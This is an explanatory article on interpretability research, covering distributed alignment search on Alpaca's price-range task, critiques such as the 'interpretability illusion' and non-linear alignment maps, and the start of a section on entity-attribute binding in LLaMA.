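Suppose the base amount is 3.50 dollars and its range is 1.30 to 8.55 (yes), while the source amount is 2.00 dollars and its range is 3.00 to 8.00 (no). The source amount is not above its lower bound, so swapping the result of that comparison into the base should change the answer to "no". The source's mid-point is 5.50, which is 2.00 away from the base amount. That is less than half the base range, 3.625, so swapping in the mid-point should leave the answer at "yes". Swapping in the whole range should also give "yes", because 3.50 lies between 3.00 and 8.00.

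If Alpaca switches to "no" after a swap, the mid-point and bracket models are wrong about that location, but a location that held only the source's final answer would also produce "no". An example in the paper's appendix distinguishes the left-boundary variable from the final answer. The base is 1.50 dollars in the range 2.50 to 7.50, which is too low, and the source is 9.50 dollars in the range 3.50 to 8.50, which is too high, so both answers are "no". But the source amount is above its lower bound and the base amount is below its upper bound, so swapping in the left-boundary variable should produce a "yes". The mid-point and bracket models both predict "no", and swapping in only the final answer would also give "no".

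Those two models make different predictions if the first source's range is 4.00 to 7.00 instead. The mid-point is still 5.50 and the mid-point model still predicts "yes", but 3.50 now lies outside the range, so the bracket model predicts "no".

The two boundary models make the same prediction whenever the swap involves the lower bound, and the second model adds a claim about the upper bound. Evidence for the second therefore also supports the first.

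### How distributed alignment search works

To run these swaps, the team needed to know which part of Alpaca's activations to replace. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, had introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) because a variable need not correspond to any particular set of neurons. They give the example of a tiny network that outputs "true" when two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are both 1. It has two hidden units,

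$$h_1 = x_1 \cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2 \cos 20^\circ,$$

and outputs "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ each hold a mixture of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, so swapping $h_1$ does not swap $x_1$. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. Replacing $x_1$ in the base with 1 should make the output true. But copying the source's $h_1$ (0.60) into the base, where $h_2$ is 0.94, gives a sum of only 1.54, so the output stays false. Rotating the vector $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Swapping the first of these coordinates and then rotating forward again gives a sum of 1.88, and the output is true, as predicted.

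In a real network nobody knows the right rotation, so DAS learns one. It takes the activation vectors $h_b$ and $h_s$ from the same layer and token on the base and the source, and computes

$$h^* = R^{-1}\big[(1 - M) \circ R\,h_b + M \circ R\,h_s\big].$$

$R$ is the rotation, written as an orthogonal matrix. $M$ is a vector with a 1 for each rotated coordinate taken from the source and a 0 for each left unchanged, and $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The network then computes its output from $h^*$. Gradient descent adjusts $R$ to bring this output closer to the causal model's prediction, while the network's weights stay fixed.

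The rotation can greatly raise IIA. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether the objects in two pairs are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. For the two intermediate equality checks, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00 in a layer of 16 neurons, while a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 0.60.

### What Boundless DAS adds

In DAS, the researcher has to choose how many coordinates to swap. Alpaca's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so trying every possible number at every location would take far too long. A researcher who tries only a few could miss the right one.

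Boundless DAS learns the size together with the rotation. A sharp cut-off would make this impossible, because moving it by a tiny amount usually changes nothing and so gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Wu and colleagues therefore start with a soft mask. For variable $j$, the share of rotated coordinate $k$ that comes from the source is

$$(M_j)_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k - b_j}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - k}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

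The boundaries $b_j$ and $b_{j+1}$ mark where the variable's coordinates begin and end, and both can take any value between 0 and 4,096. The temperature $\beta$ controls how blurred these boundaries are.

Suppose the boundaries are 0 and 300. Training starts with $\beta = 50$. At this setting, coordinate 200 takes 86% of its value from the source, coordinate 300 takes 50% and coordinate 400 takes 12%. Moving the upper boundary changes all three shares, so the gradient indicates whether a wider or narrower mask would help. The team gradually lowers $\beta$ to 0.1. By then, coordinate 299 comes almost entirely from the source and coordinate 301 almost entirely from the base.

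Throughout, training minimises

$$\sum_{b,s} \mathrm{CE}\big(N_{R,M}(b, s),\; C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\big).$$

Here $N_{R,M}(b,s)$ is Alpaca's output on the base $b$ after the soft swap from the source $s$, and $C_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the causal model's output on $b$ when the variable $V$ is set to its value on $s$. The cross-entropy, CE, is low when Alpaca gives the causal model's answer a high probability. For the final test, the team rounds the mask to zeros and ones, so each coordinate comes wholly from one input.

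Each search used 20,000 training examples and a separate test set of 1,000. The rotation matrix alone contains 16.8 million adjustable numbers. With so many, the search might find directions that produce the predicted answers but don't play that role when Alpaca runs normally. Researchers still dispute how far to trust learned alignments.

### Where the boundary checks appear

The team searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers (every fifth layer from 0 to 30), at every token from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. They ran each search from three random starting points and kept the best result. The table gives the highest IIA at any layer and token. The baseline uses a random rotation in place of the learned one. The last column shows how far the score rises from the baseline towards Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85.

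| Causal model | Best IIA | Baseline | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | about 0.50 | 114% |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | about 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | about 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | about 0.60 | 48% |

With 1,000 test examples, sampling error is about one percentage point, so the difference between the two pairs of models is real. The left-boundary model's lead over the two-boundary model means less, because a search for two variables at once has to satisfy more predictions.

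Both boundary models score slightly above Alpaca's own accuracy. Wu and colleagues suggest that a swap sometimes puts Alpaca in a better state than its own computation would. Since the training rewards correct predictions, the learned directions may also correct some of Alpaca's mistakes.

High scores for the boundary models cluster around layer 10 at position 75, a token or two after the digits of the amount, and in later layers at the last token of the prompt. Scores drop sharply in between, at positions 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca finishes checking the boundaries at around position 75 and later copies the results to the last token, where it has to answer. Attention heads must do this copying, but the study did not look for them.

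The low scores of the other two models are harder to interpret because the search began one token before the amount and never covered the range itself. The mid-point and the pair of bounds depend only on the instruction, so Alpaca could store them at the tokens of the range, where attention heads could read them once the amount arrives. A network that stored the range early and then checked the amount against each bound would fit the bracket model at the earlier tokens and the boundary models at the later ones. The results are good evidence against a swappable copy of the range at the tokens after the amount, but Alpaca might still form one earlier. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), the project's web page, acknowledges that the method doesn't support firm conclusions when an alignment fails.

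In successful runs, each boundary variable took up 5 to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096. When a search found nothing, the mask usually shrank to zero. Even 200 dimensions is a lot for a yes-or-no value, which could fit along a single direction. The width may depend partly on the training set-up. The published loss has no term for width, but the code in *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial by the paper's first author, adds a penalty that grows with width. On the two-name task, *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) reports masks covering 15% and 47% of the dimensions for two variables.

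### Do the alignments hold up on other prompts?

The simplest check is to replace the learned rotation with a random one. For the two-boundary model at layer 10, position 75, this lowers IIA from 0.83 to 0.53, which is close to chance. So the higher IIA depends on the learned directions, and swapping an arbitrary few hundred directions at that location would not produce it.

The other checks change the inputs. The correlation in the table below compares the pattern of scores across layers and tokens with the pattern in the main experiment for the same causal model. A high value means that the swap works in the same places.

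| Inputs | Causal model | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only questions Alpaca gets right | both boundaries | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only questions Alpaca gets wrong | both boundaries | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Range fixed at 5.49 to 8.49 (used in training) | left boundary | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Range fixed at 2.51 to 5.51 (new) | left boundary | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
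| Unrelated sentence before the prompt | both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" as the answers | both boundaries | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The most convincing test used a new range. The team trained the rotation only on the range 5.49 to 8.49, then tested it on 2.51 to 5.51 without further training. The IIA matched Alpaca's accuracy in both cases, so the learned directions seem to track how the amount compares with whatever lower bound the prompt gives. A direction that only separated amounts above 5.49 from amounts below it would have failed on many swaps in the new range, where an amount such as 4.00 dollars is above the lower bound rather than below it. Both ranges are 3.00 dollars wide, so the test doesn't cover changes in width.

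For the unrelated text, the team used 20 short sentences written by GPT-4, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap." These sentences also move the price question further along the prompt, so the alignment doesn't depend on the amount being at the same position as in training.

The variables also transfer when Alpaca has to answer "True" or "False", so the swaps do not work only by making the word "yes" or "no" more likely. The transfer is weakest in the top layers at the last token, and leaving out the top three raises the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca combines the boundary checks with the answer words only near the end of its computation.

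The IIA of 0.71 on questions Alpaca gets wrong is weaker evidence than it looks. Wu and colleagues compare it with an accuracy of zero, and suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these questions but narrowly misses the right output. Zero is too low a baseline, because a swap that has no effect can still count as a success. Alpaca keeps giving its wrong answer, which matches the causal model's prediction whenever the swap should reverse the correct answer. With a yes-or-no task, that could easily happen about half the time. The correlation of 0.84 is better evidence, because it suggests that the same layers and tokens matter whether Alpaca is right or wrong.

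### A random network can score 0.69

DAS can also find apparent structure in an untrained network. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on their equality task. DAS could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was much larger than the 16-dimensional input. A larger network gives DAS more random directions to search.

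Wu and colleagues repeated this check on a LLaMA-7B with random weights, which has the same architecture as Alpaca but an accuracy near zero on the price task. In its first layer, the IIA ranged from 0 to 0.69 depending on the token, while always predicting the most common answer would score 0.66. Boundless DAS had found directions that make the network output "yes" or "no", but these directions carried little information about which answer was right. The team could also find directions that made it output "dog" and "give".

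The random network's IIA fell to zero on every robustness check, and when the team applied the learned rotation to a second LLaMA-7B with different random weights. Alpaca's alignments kept almost the same IIA on the same robustness checks, which is much stronger evidence of real structure than an IIA of 0.86 alone.

The weaker causal models' best scores, 0.70 and 0.72, are barely above what the method reached in the random network, which can't do the task. The comparison is rough, since the team searched one layer of the random network and seven layers of Alpaca.

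### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

Wu's tutorial reruns the left-boundary test on an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B. The network answers 92% of the price questions correctly. The tutorial tests only one location, layer 15 at token 80, where the IIA is 0.96. As in the original study, the IIA is a little above the network's accuracy.

This confirms that the published method gives the expected result, but it comes from the same researcher and uses the same task and family of models. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication of the price experiment or repeated it on a newer model. It is therefore unknown whether current models use the two boundary checks. They should be much easier to study on this task than Alpaca, because fewer errors would complicate the scores.

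### How might the comparison itself work?

The study finds where Alpaca holds the result of each boundary check, but not how it compares the two numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) traced a simpler comparison in much more detail in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a newer model about the same size as Alpaca, prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is".

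By layer 13, Qwen represents the size of each number along a single direction at that number's own position. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the position of the second, where it lies along a different direction, nearly at right angles to the one for the second number. The residual stream there now contains the sum

$$v_1 f_1(y_1) + v_2 f_2(y_2),$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two numbers, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two directions, and the functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ convert each number into a distance along its direction. Every pair of numbers becomes a point on a plane, and a straight line across the plane separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.

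Qwen compares the numbers in two steps rather than simply applying that line. Some neurons in the layer-14 MLP respond only when the numbers fall within certain intervals, and others compare the numbers within a limited region. Neurons in the layer-15 MLP combine these partial results into a comparison that works across the whole range. After that layer, a single direction represents the result as yes or no.

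To test the steps, the team replaced only the two number directions, which changed Qwen's answer in the predicted way. The same replacement worked much less well when they held 12 of the comparing neurons at their original values. They also found that Qwen represents which number is larger by its place in the prompt. When they took activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 and inserted them while Qwen was processing 3 and 10, it answered "3". The inserted activations carried the information that the first number is larger, not the number 60.

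These results go further than those of Hanna and colleagues on GPT-2, where removing the directions that put years in order hardly affected the answers. The neurons that work on limited intervals resemble the features that Dunefsky and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP 10, each of which responds to a certain range of start years.

The three-number version of the task is closer to the price question. At the positions of the second and third numbers, Qwen stores a yes-or-no value for whether that number is the largest so far. The price prompt also contains three numbers, with the amount last, and Alpaca's boundary checks appear just after it. Alpaca might bring the two bounds to the amount's position and compare the amount with them there, but nobody has tested this, and finding a maximum differs from checking a range. Hindupur and colleagues also caution that their swaps show which directions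 are sufficient to change Qwen's answer, but Qwen may have other ways to reach it.

### Why does Alpaca get 15% of the questions wrong?

Wu and colleagues did not analyse the errors, so their causes are unknown. The range evidently matters, since accuracy was about 94% on both fixed ranges and 85% on random ones. A natural next step would be to sort the errors by how close the amount is to the nearest bound, because if Alpaca represents prices imprecisely, most of its errors should be on amounts near a bound.

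Studies of other models make this plausible. Sasaki and colleagues found that newer models lose accuracy when two quantities with units are nearly equal, though the units may cause much of that loss. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on numbers in different notations, such as $5.7 \times 10^2$ and 580. Llama-2-7B, the successor to the model Alpaca is built on, picked the larger number 50.8% of the time, no better than guessing, but a linear probe on its activations identified the larger number with 98.4% accuracy.

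In that case the error arises after the comparison, which fits Wu and colleagues' suggestion that Alpaca narrowly misses the right output. But a successful probe doesn't show that later layers use the information. Yuchi and colleagues also report that their models compare numbers perfectly when both are in the same notation. Alpaca's prices are all in the same notation, so its errors may have a different cause.

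Alpaca's errors also limit the IIA that any of the four causal models can reach, because each model always gives the right answer and so cannot predict Alpaca's mistakes. Wu and colleagues point out that a causal model that made the same mistakes as the network could in principle reach an IIA of 1, even if the network often got the task wrong. One candidate would be a model that treats amounts close to a bound as uncertain.

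### Causal models that nobody tested

Some alternatives would pass the same swap tests as the left-boundary model. Suppose Alpaca stores the difference $x - l$ instead of a yes-or-no value. Only the sign of the difference affects the answer, so swapping it in has the same predicted result as swapping in the yes-or-no variable, and these experiments could not distinguish the two, however many are run. The same is true if Alpaca stores the amount and the lower bound side by side and a later layer compares them.

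This happened in one of Geiger and colleagues' own experiments, on a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence entails another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word entails the second, with an IIA of 1.00. They then searched inside that subspace for the identity of the first word alone and found it with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. In their equality network, the same kind of search scored about 0.50, which is chance, so that network seems to store whether two objects are equal without keeping the objects.

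Wu and colleagues report no such test for Alpaca. A subspace with hundreds of dimensions could easily hold two prices, so the swaps are better evidence that Alpaca treats the two bounds separately than that it has already reduced each comparison to a yes or a no. A second search within the learned subspace, for the amount or the lower bound, could help settle whether it has.

Finding a model that differs more from the four is harder, because a low IIA doesn't indicate what is missing. Li and colleagues have since developed a method that groups inputs by whether swaps between them succeed. They used it to find missing variables in their logic task but did not apply it to prices.

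## Does a successful swap show that the model uses the variable?

A successful swap shows that replacing certain activations changes the output as the causal model predicts. The network may not use those activations that way without the intervention. This concern is greatest for learned alignments, such as those from DAS.

### A swap can activate a dormant direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how a swap can succeed along a direction that normally has no effect on the output. Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 1 for one kind of input and −1 for another, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 on every input, though changing it would affect later layers. Swapping either unit alone therefore does nothing.

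Now swap along the diagonal between them, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. Swapping along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h^* = h_b + (v \cdot h_s - v \cdot h_b)\, v,$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source. If the base is (−1, 0) and the source is (1, 0), the swap adds (1, 1) and the result is (0, 1). The second unit is now 1, which never happens on a real input, and the output changes. If the base and source trade places, the second unit becomes −1. The output therefore follows the source, as if $v$ carried the variable.

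An MLP can contain many such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 hidden values and compresses them into the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the hidden space's 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later, though many of them vary with the input.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in the two-name task. MLP 8 sits between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which read it. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for position in MLP 8's hidden values and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. They calculated a third direction without DAS, the one in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other.

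Each swap was between two sentences that differ only in whether Mary or John comes first, so a fully successful swap makes GPT-2 answer "John". The middle column of the table shows how far the logit difference fell, as a share of its original value. A fall of more than 100% means that GPT-2 prefers "John" on average.

| What the team swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
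|---|---|---|
| All of MLP 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in MLP 8 | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, only the part the name movers' queries read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction calculated from the name movers' attention | 111.5% | 45.1% |

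Swapping all of MLP 8 slightly strengthens the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removes nearly half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappears without the ignored part, as in the two-unit example. The residual stream direction, by contrast, keeps most of its effect in the same kind of test. It is also close to the direction calculated from the name movers, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions. The team also confirmed that the S-inhibition heads write to it.

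Testing on new sentences did not expose the problem in MLP 8, even though the test set used different names, objects, places and templates from the training set. Swapping 100 dimensions in MLP 8 produced a slightly stronger version of the same effect, so the problem isn't limited to single directions.

The same mechanism may explain why a fact can be edited in layers that don't seem to store it. A method called ROME changes what a model recalls, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in, with a small edit to one MLP's output weights, and Hase and colleagues found that this works even in such layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues closely reproduced ROME's edits with interventions along a single direction. These interventions stopped working almost completely when the team removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore.

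### Is it an illusion?

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, written by the five researchers behind the Alpaca study and two others, accepts that swaps can work in this way but rejects the word "illusion". It argues that activations naturally vary in directions that the next layer ignores, so even a good alignment will usually include some of that variation.

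Their example is a toy network from the original paper, with three hidden units whose values are $(x, 0, x)$ and an output of $2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the faithful direction and the diagonal between the first two as the illusory one. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, a swap along either direction changes the output to 5. Wu's group then removed the part of the third unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, which left (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with this remainder changed the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect, so the test would reject the supposedly faithful direction.

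That result depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1 before swapping, and the output then changes all the way to 5. (In a footnote, Wu's group expects rescaling to make the loss larger, but it works out smaller.) The rescaled test still doesn't separate the two directions, because the illusory diagonal passes it too. The output depends on the hidden units only through $2h_2 + h_3$, so both directions have the same remainder once it is rescaled. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this network, since rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer reverses the two directions' roles.

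The argument about GPT-2 is more important. In the reply, Wu's group points out that the MLP 8 swap changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. Their own run of DAS gave about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. They also object to measuring success by the fall in logit difference, because the logit difference can halve without changing the answer. This happens, for example, when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

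Counting changed answers can also give a score near zero to a component that carries relevant information, so Makelov and colleagues had good reason to look at the logits as well. In the reply's other results, Wu's group ran DAS on the heads of layer 8 one at a time, and every head scored 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Even together, those two scored below 20%. Several heads share the position signal, so changing one of them rarely changes the answer.

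The two sides largely agree on the measurements but disagree about how to describe MLP 8. It might contain two position signals that normally cancel, in which case the swap revealed something real by changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely. They argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating heads should contain such a direction, and they found an even stronger one after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Finding such a direction is therefore poor evidence that the network learned it.

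Méloux and colleagues see the dispute as one about goals. A direction that predicts and controls outputs is useful for that purpose however it works, but if it works through a dormant pathway, it gives the wrong description of what the network normally does. Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the conference version of the original paper.

### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

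DAS rotates the activations before it swaps them, but the theory of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation. With an alignment map $\phi$, the swap becomes

$$h^* = \phi^{-1}\big[(1 - M) \circ \phi(h_b) + M \circ \phi(h_s)\big],$$

where $M$ again marks the coordinates to take from the source. DAS is the case in which $\phi$ is a rotation.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on $\phi$, a perfect alignment exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task, under five assumptions:

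- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all finite texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place.
- The network solves the task.

These are fairly mild. The team also proved that transformers with random initial weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if one ignores rounding.

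Roughly, the proof works because the activations identify the input exactly, so a sufficiently complicated map can compute any variable's value from them. After a swap, the map can convert the new combination of values into an activation that produces the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

The team tested how far this happens in practice, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on a version of the two-name task. The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person introduced. They trained a reversible neural network to serve as $\phi$. Pythia models with random weights can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but with this map they reached an IIA of 100% at every size.

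Rotations gave a more informative result. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map reached nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step, while the best rotation's IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues lean towards thinking that the model represents the variable linearly, but they say they can't justify this formally. Rotations also sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy, so they may learn part of the task too.

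The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that it can be found or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its IIA was low. In a separate task that involved comparing two pairs of objects, none of their maps got much above 50% for an algorithm that stores only the first object, though the theorem implies that a perfect map exists.

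Geiger and colleagues responded to the theorem in their 2025 paper on computational explanation. They accept it, and even grant that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, since the right map gives perfect control over the output. But they argue that most of these algorithms explain very little. Researchers usually want to know what a network will do on untried inputs or after further training, and a map that fits only the tested inputs can't predict this.

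On this view, a map should count only if it still works when the input changes. For example, if the network compares amounts with bounds in general, the same variable should take the right value in the same place when a price is in Turkish lira instead of dollars. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict whether models would answer changed versions of a task correctly.

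Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks, and they don't propose linearity as a general rule. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a non-linear form, though Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable stored that way in a pretrained large language model. A rotation is therefore a reasonable default, but it could miss a non-linear variable. Using a more flexible map to look for one requires much stronger evidence that the map works on new inputs.

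### Swaps can produce activations that never occur naturally

Even a simple coordinate swap can produce an activation unlike any that occurs naturally in the network. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that for any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes, swapping coordinates between enough pairs of points will eventually produce a point outside the shape.

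They also measured the effect in language models using earth mover's distance, which is small when two clouds of points nearly coincide and grows as they move apart. Boundless DAS on the price task, a replication of an intervention from Feng and Steinhardt's work on entities, and reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder all produced activations farther from the natural ones than two natural samples are from each other.

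A swap can be harmless even if it creates a combination of activations that never occurs naturally. Suppose Alpaca's signal for "above the lower bound" grows with the amount, but later layers use only whether the signal is positive. Swapping the signal from a 9.50-dollar prompt into a 3.50-dollar prompt then pairs a large signal with a small amount, but later layers would still correctly treat the signal as a "yes" for that check.

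An unnatural activation may produce the predicted answer by a route that the network doesn't otherwise use. Grant and colleagues built a small example with three hidden units, in which a total above zero means class A. Natural class-A inputs activate only the first or the second unit, and natural class-B inputs activate none. To turn B into A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes. One of the two B inputs then counts as A, which would look like a success to someone who checked only the answer, but it counts as A only because the third unit has become active.

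The same change can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, the altered activation still gives A while a context signal is below 0.75, but gives a third class, C, above that. With natural activations, the signal can't produce C until it reaches 1. A test that kept the signal below 0.75 would miss this effect.

Whether a departure from natural activations matters depends on the claim. If the later layers together produce the same output as they would for a natural activation, the departure doesn't undermine a claim about that output. It can still mislead a researcher who wants to know what one of those layers does. Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

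They do have a way to reduce the departures. During the DAS search, they add the penalty

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h^* - \bar{h} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(h^*, \bar{h}),$$

where $h^*$ is the activation after the swap and $\bar{h}$ is the average of natural activations in which the variables have the values the swap is meant to produce. On the price task, a small weight on this penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. So the high IIA there doesn't depend on the full departure that ordinary Boundless DAS produces, though some remains.

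In an artificial classification task, a variant of the penalty also produced alignments that transferred better to new classes. Across 30 runs, alignments that departed further from natural activations tended to have lower IIA on the new classes, and differences in departure accounted for 73% of the variation in that IIA. When two alignments have the same IIA, this is some reason to prefer the one that stays closer to natural activations.

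### More than one causal model can pass

A swap that avoids all these problems still might not single out one explanation. Méloux and colleagues tested this on networks small enough to check almost every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for this checks that at least one input is true and rules out the case where both are. Another checks for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and accepts either.

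The team tried two candidate algorithms and found perfect alignments for both. In total, 159 ways of matching the algorithms' variables to groups of neurons had an IIA of 1, even after leaving out matches that were only narrower versions of others. All of these used whole neurons, so many perfect alignments can exist without rotations or flexible maps. Starting from circuits didn't settle on one interpretation either. The team found 85 parts of the network that computed the right answer on their own, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each.

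As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to about 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one such alignment.

These numbers probably overstate the problem for the price task. "Exclusive or" has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong algorithm could fail on only 16 pairs of base and source. The price task has a huge number of pairs, and the swaps separated Wu and colleagues' four candidates. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer alternatives when a network had to learn up to four tasks at once, and language models learn far more than four. But nobody has shown that the alternatives disappear in large models.

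Identifying which algorithm a network runs therefore requires stricter criteria than a high IIA. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity wasn't enough to single out one algorithm.

### Boundless DAS can also come back empty-handed

DAS can't fit every hypothesis to every trained network. If it could, a high IIA would mean nothing. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, searched Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for the carries in addition. The model is open, and its developers released checkpoints from several stages of training. DAS failed to find the carries, even though probes could read them from the model's activations.

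Dalton then used Boundless DAS to swap the carry coming into one column. In 234 + 152, for example, nothing carries into the tens column, and the answer is 386. Swapping in a carry of 1 from another problem should give 396. Dalton chose pairs of problems in which the swap should change only one digit, and counted a success only if the whole answer matched the prediction.

This happened in one of 64 held-out pairs (1.6%) for a checkpoint from early in the model's post-training, and in eight (12.5%) for the final model. Replacing all the activations at eight tokens in layer 27, just before the model computed the chosen column, never produced the predicted answer. Using the probes' directions to change the carry didn't work either.

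This test is much harder than the yes-or-no price task, and failing it doesn't show that Olmo adds without carries. Dalton notes that the search may have covered the wrong places or used poor settings, or that the model may represent carries in a form the hypothesis didn't allow for.

### Which checks answer which objection?

A check that catches one problem can miss another. For example, testing with new names exposed the problem with the non-linear maps in Pythia but missed the one with the direction in MLP 8 of GPT-2, which passed a test with new names. The table lists the most useful checks for each problem and how the price result does on them.

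| Possible problem | Useful checks | The price task |
|---|---|---|
| The swap activates a dormant direction | Search the residual stream; swap the whole component; remove the part that later layers ignore | The search used the residual stream, where the risk is lower |
| The alignment map does the work | Use only rotations; repeat with random weights; test on new kinds of input | Alpaca's scores held up on new inputs, while the random network's fell to zero |
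| The activations are unnatural | Measure the departure; penalise it; vary the context | The departure is real, but a penalty reduced it without lowering IIA |
| Another causal model also passes | Choose pairs on which the candidates disagree; search inside the learned directions for the original inputs | Two of four candidates did poorly; nobody has reported a search inside the directions |

Makelov and colleagues found nearly the same position direction in GPT-2's residual stream without training on swaps, by working backwards from the heads that read it. The price variables in Alpaca lack this further support. Getting it would first require tracing which heads or MLPs read the results of the boundary checks.

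## How do language models record which attribute belongs to which entity?

Suppose a language model reads "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." To answer a question about Bob, the model has to record which person goes with which country as well as the names themselves, because swapping the countries would change the answer but not the set of words. Feng and Steinhardt call this the binding problem. The next text might put Alice in Italy, so the model can't learn the pairing in training and must store it in its activations as it reads.

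The experiments mainly used LLaMA-30B, which Meta released in 2023. Each prompt describes two people, asks which city one of them lives in, and ends with the start of an answer, such as "Bob lives in the city of". The network has to find Bob's country in the text and then recall that country's capital from training.

### Four steps and two predictions

Number the pairs from 0, so that Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. Feng and Steinhardt propose that the network works as follows:

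1. For pair $k$, it forms a binding ID, an abstract tag that depends on $k$ but not on the particular name or country.
2. At the name, its activations encode the name and the tag.
3. At the country, its activations encode the country and the same tag.
4. To answer a question about a person, it finds the country whose tag matches that person's.

Two binding functions express the second and third steps. $\Gamma_E(e, k)$ is the activation for entity $e$ with tag $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a, k)$ is the activation for attribute $a$ with tag $k$. The example text then produces

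$$\Gamma_E(\text{Alice}, 0),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{France}, 0),\quad \Gamma_E(\text{Bob}, 1),\quad \Gamma_A(\text{Thailand}, 1).$$

The hypothesis also requires that nothing else in these activations affects the answer, so the activations at "France", for example, can't contain a usable copy of "Alice".

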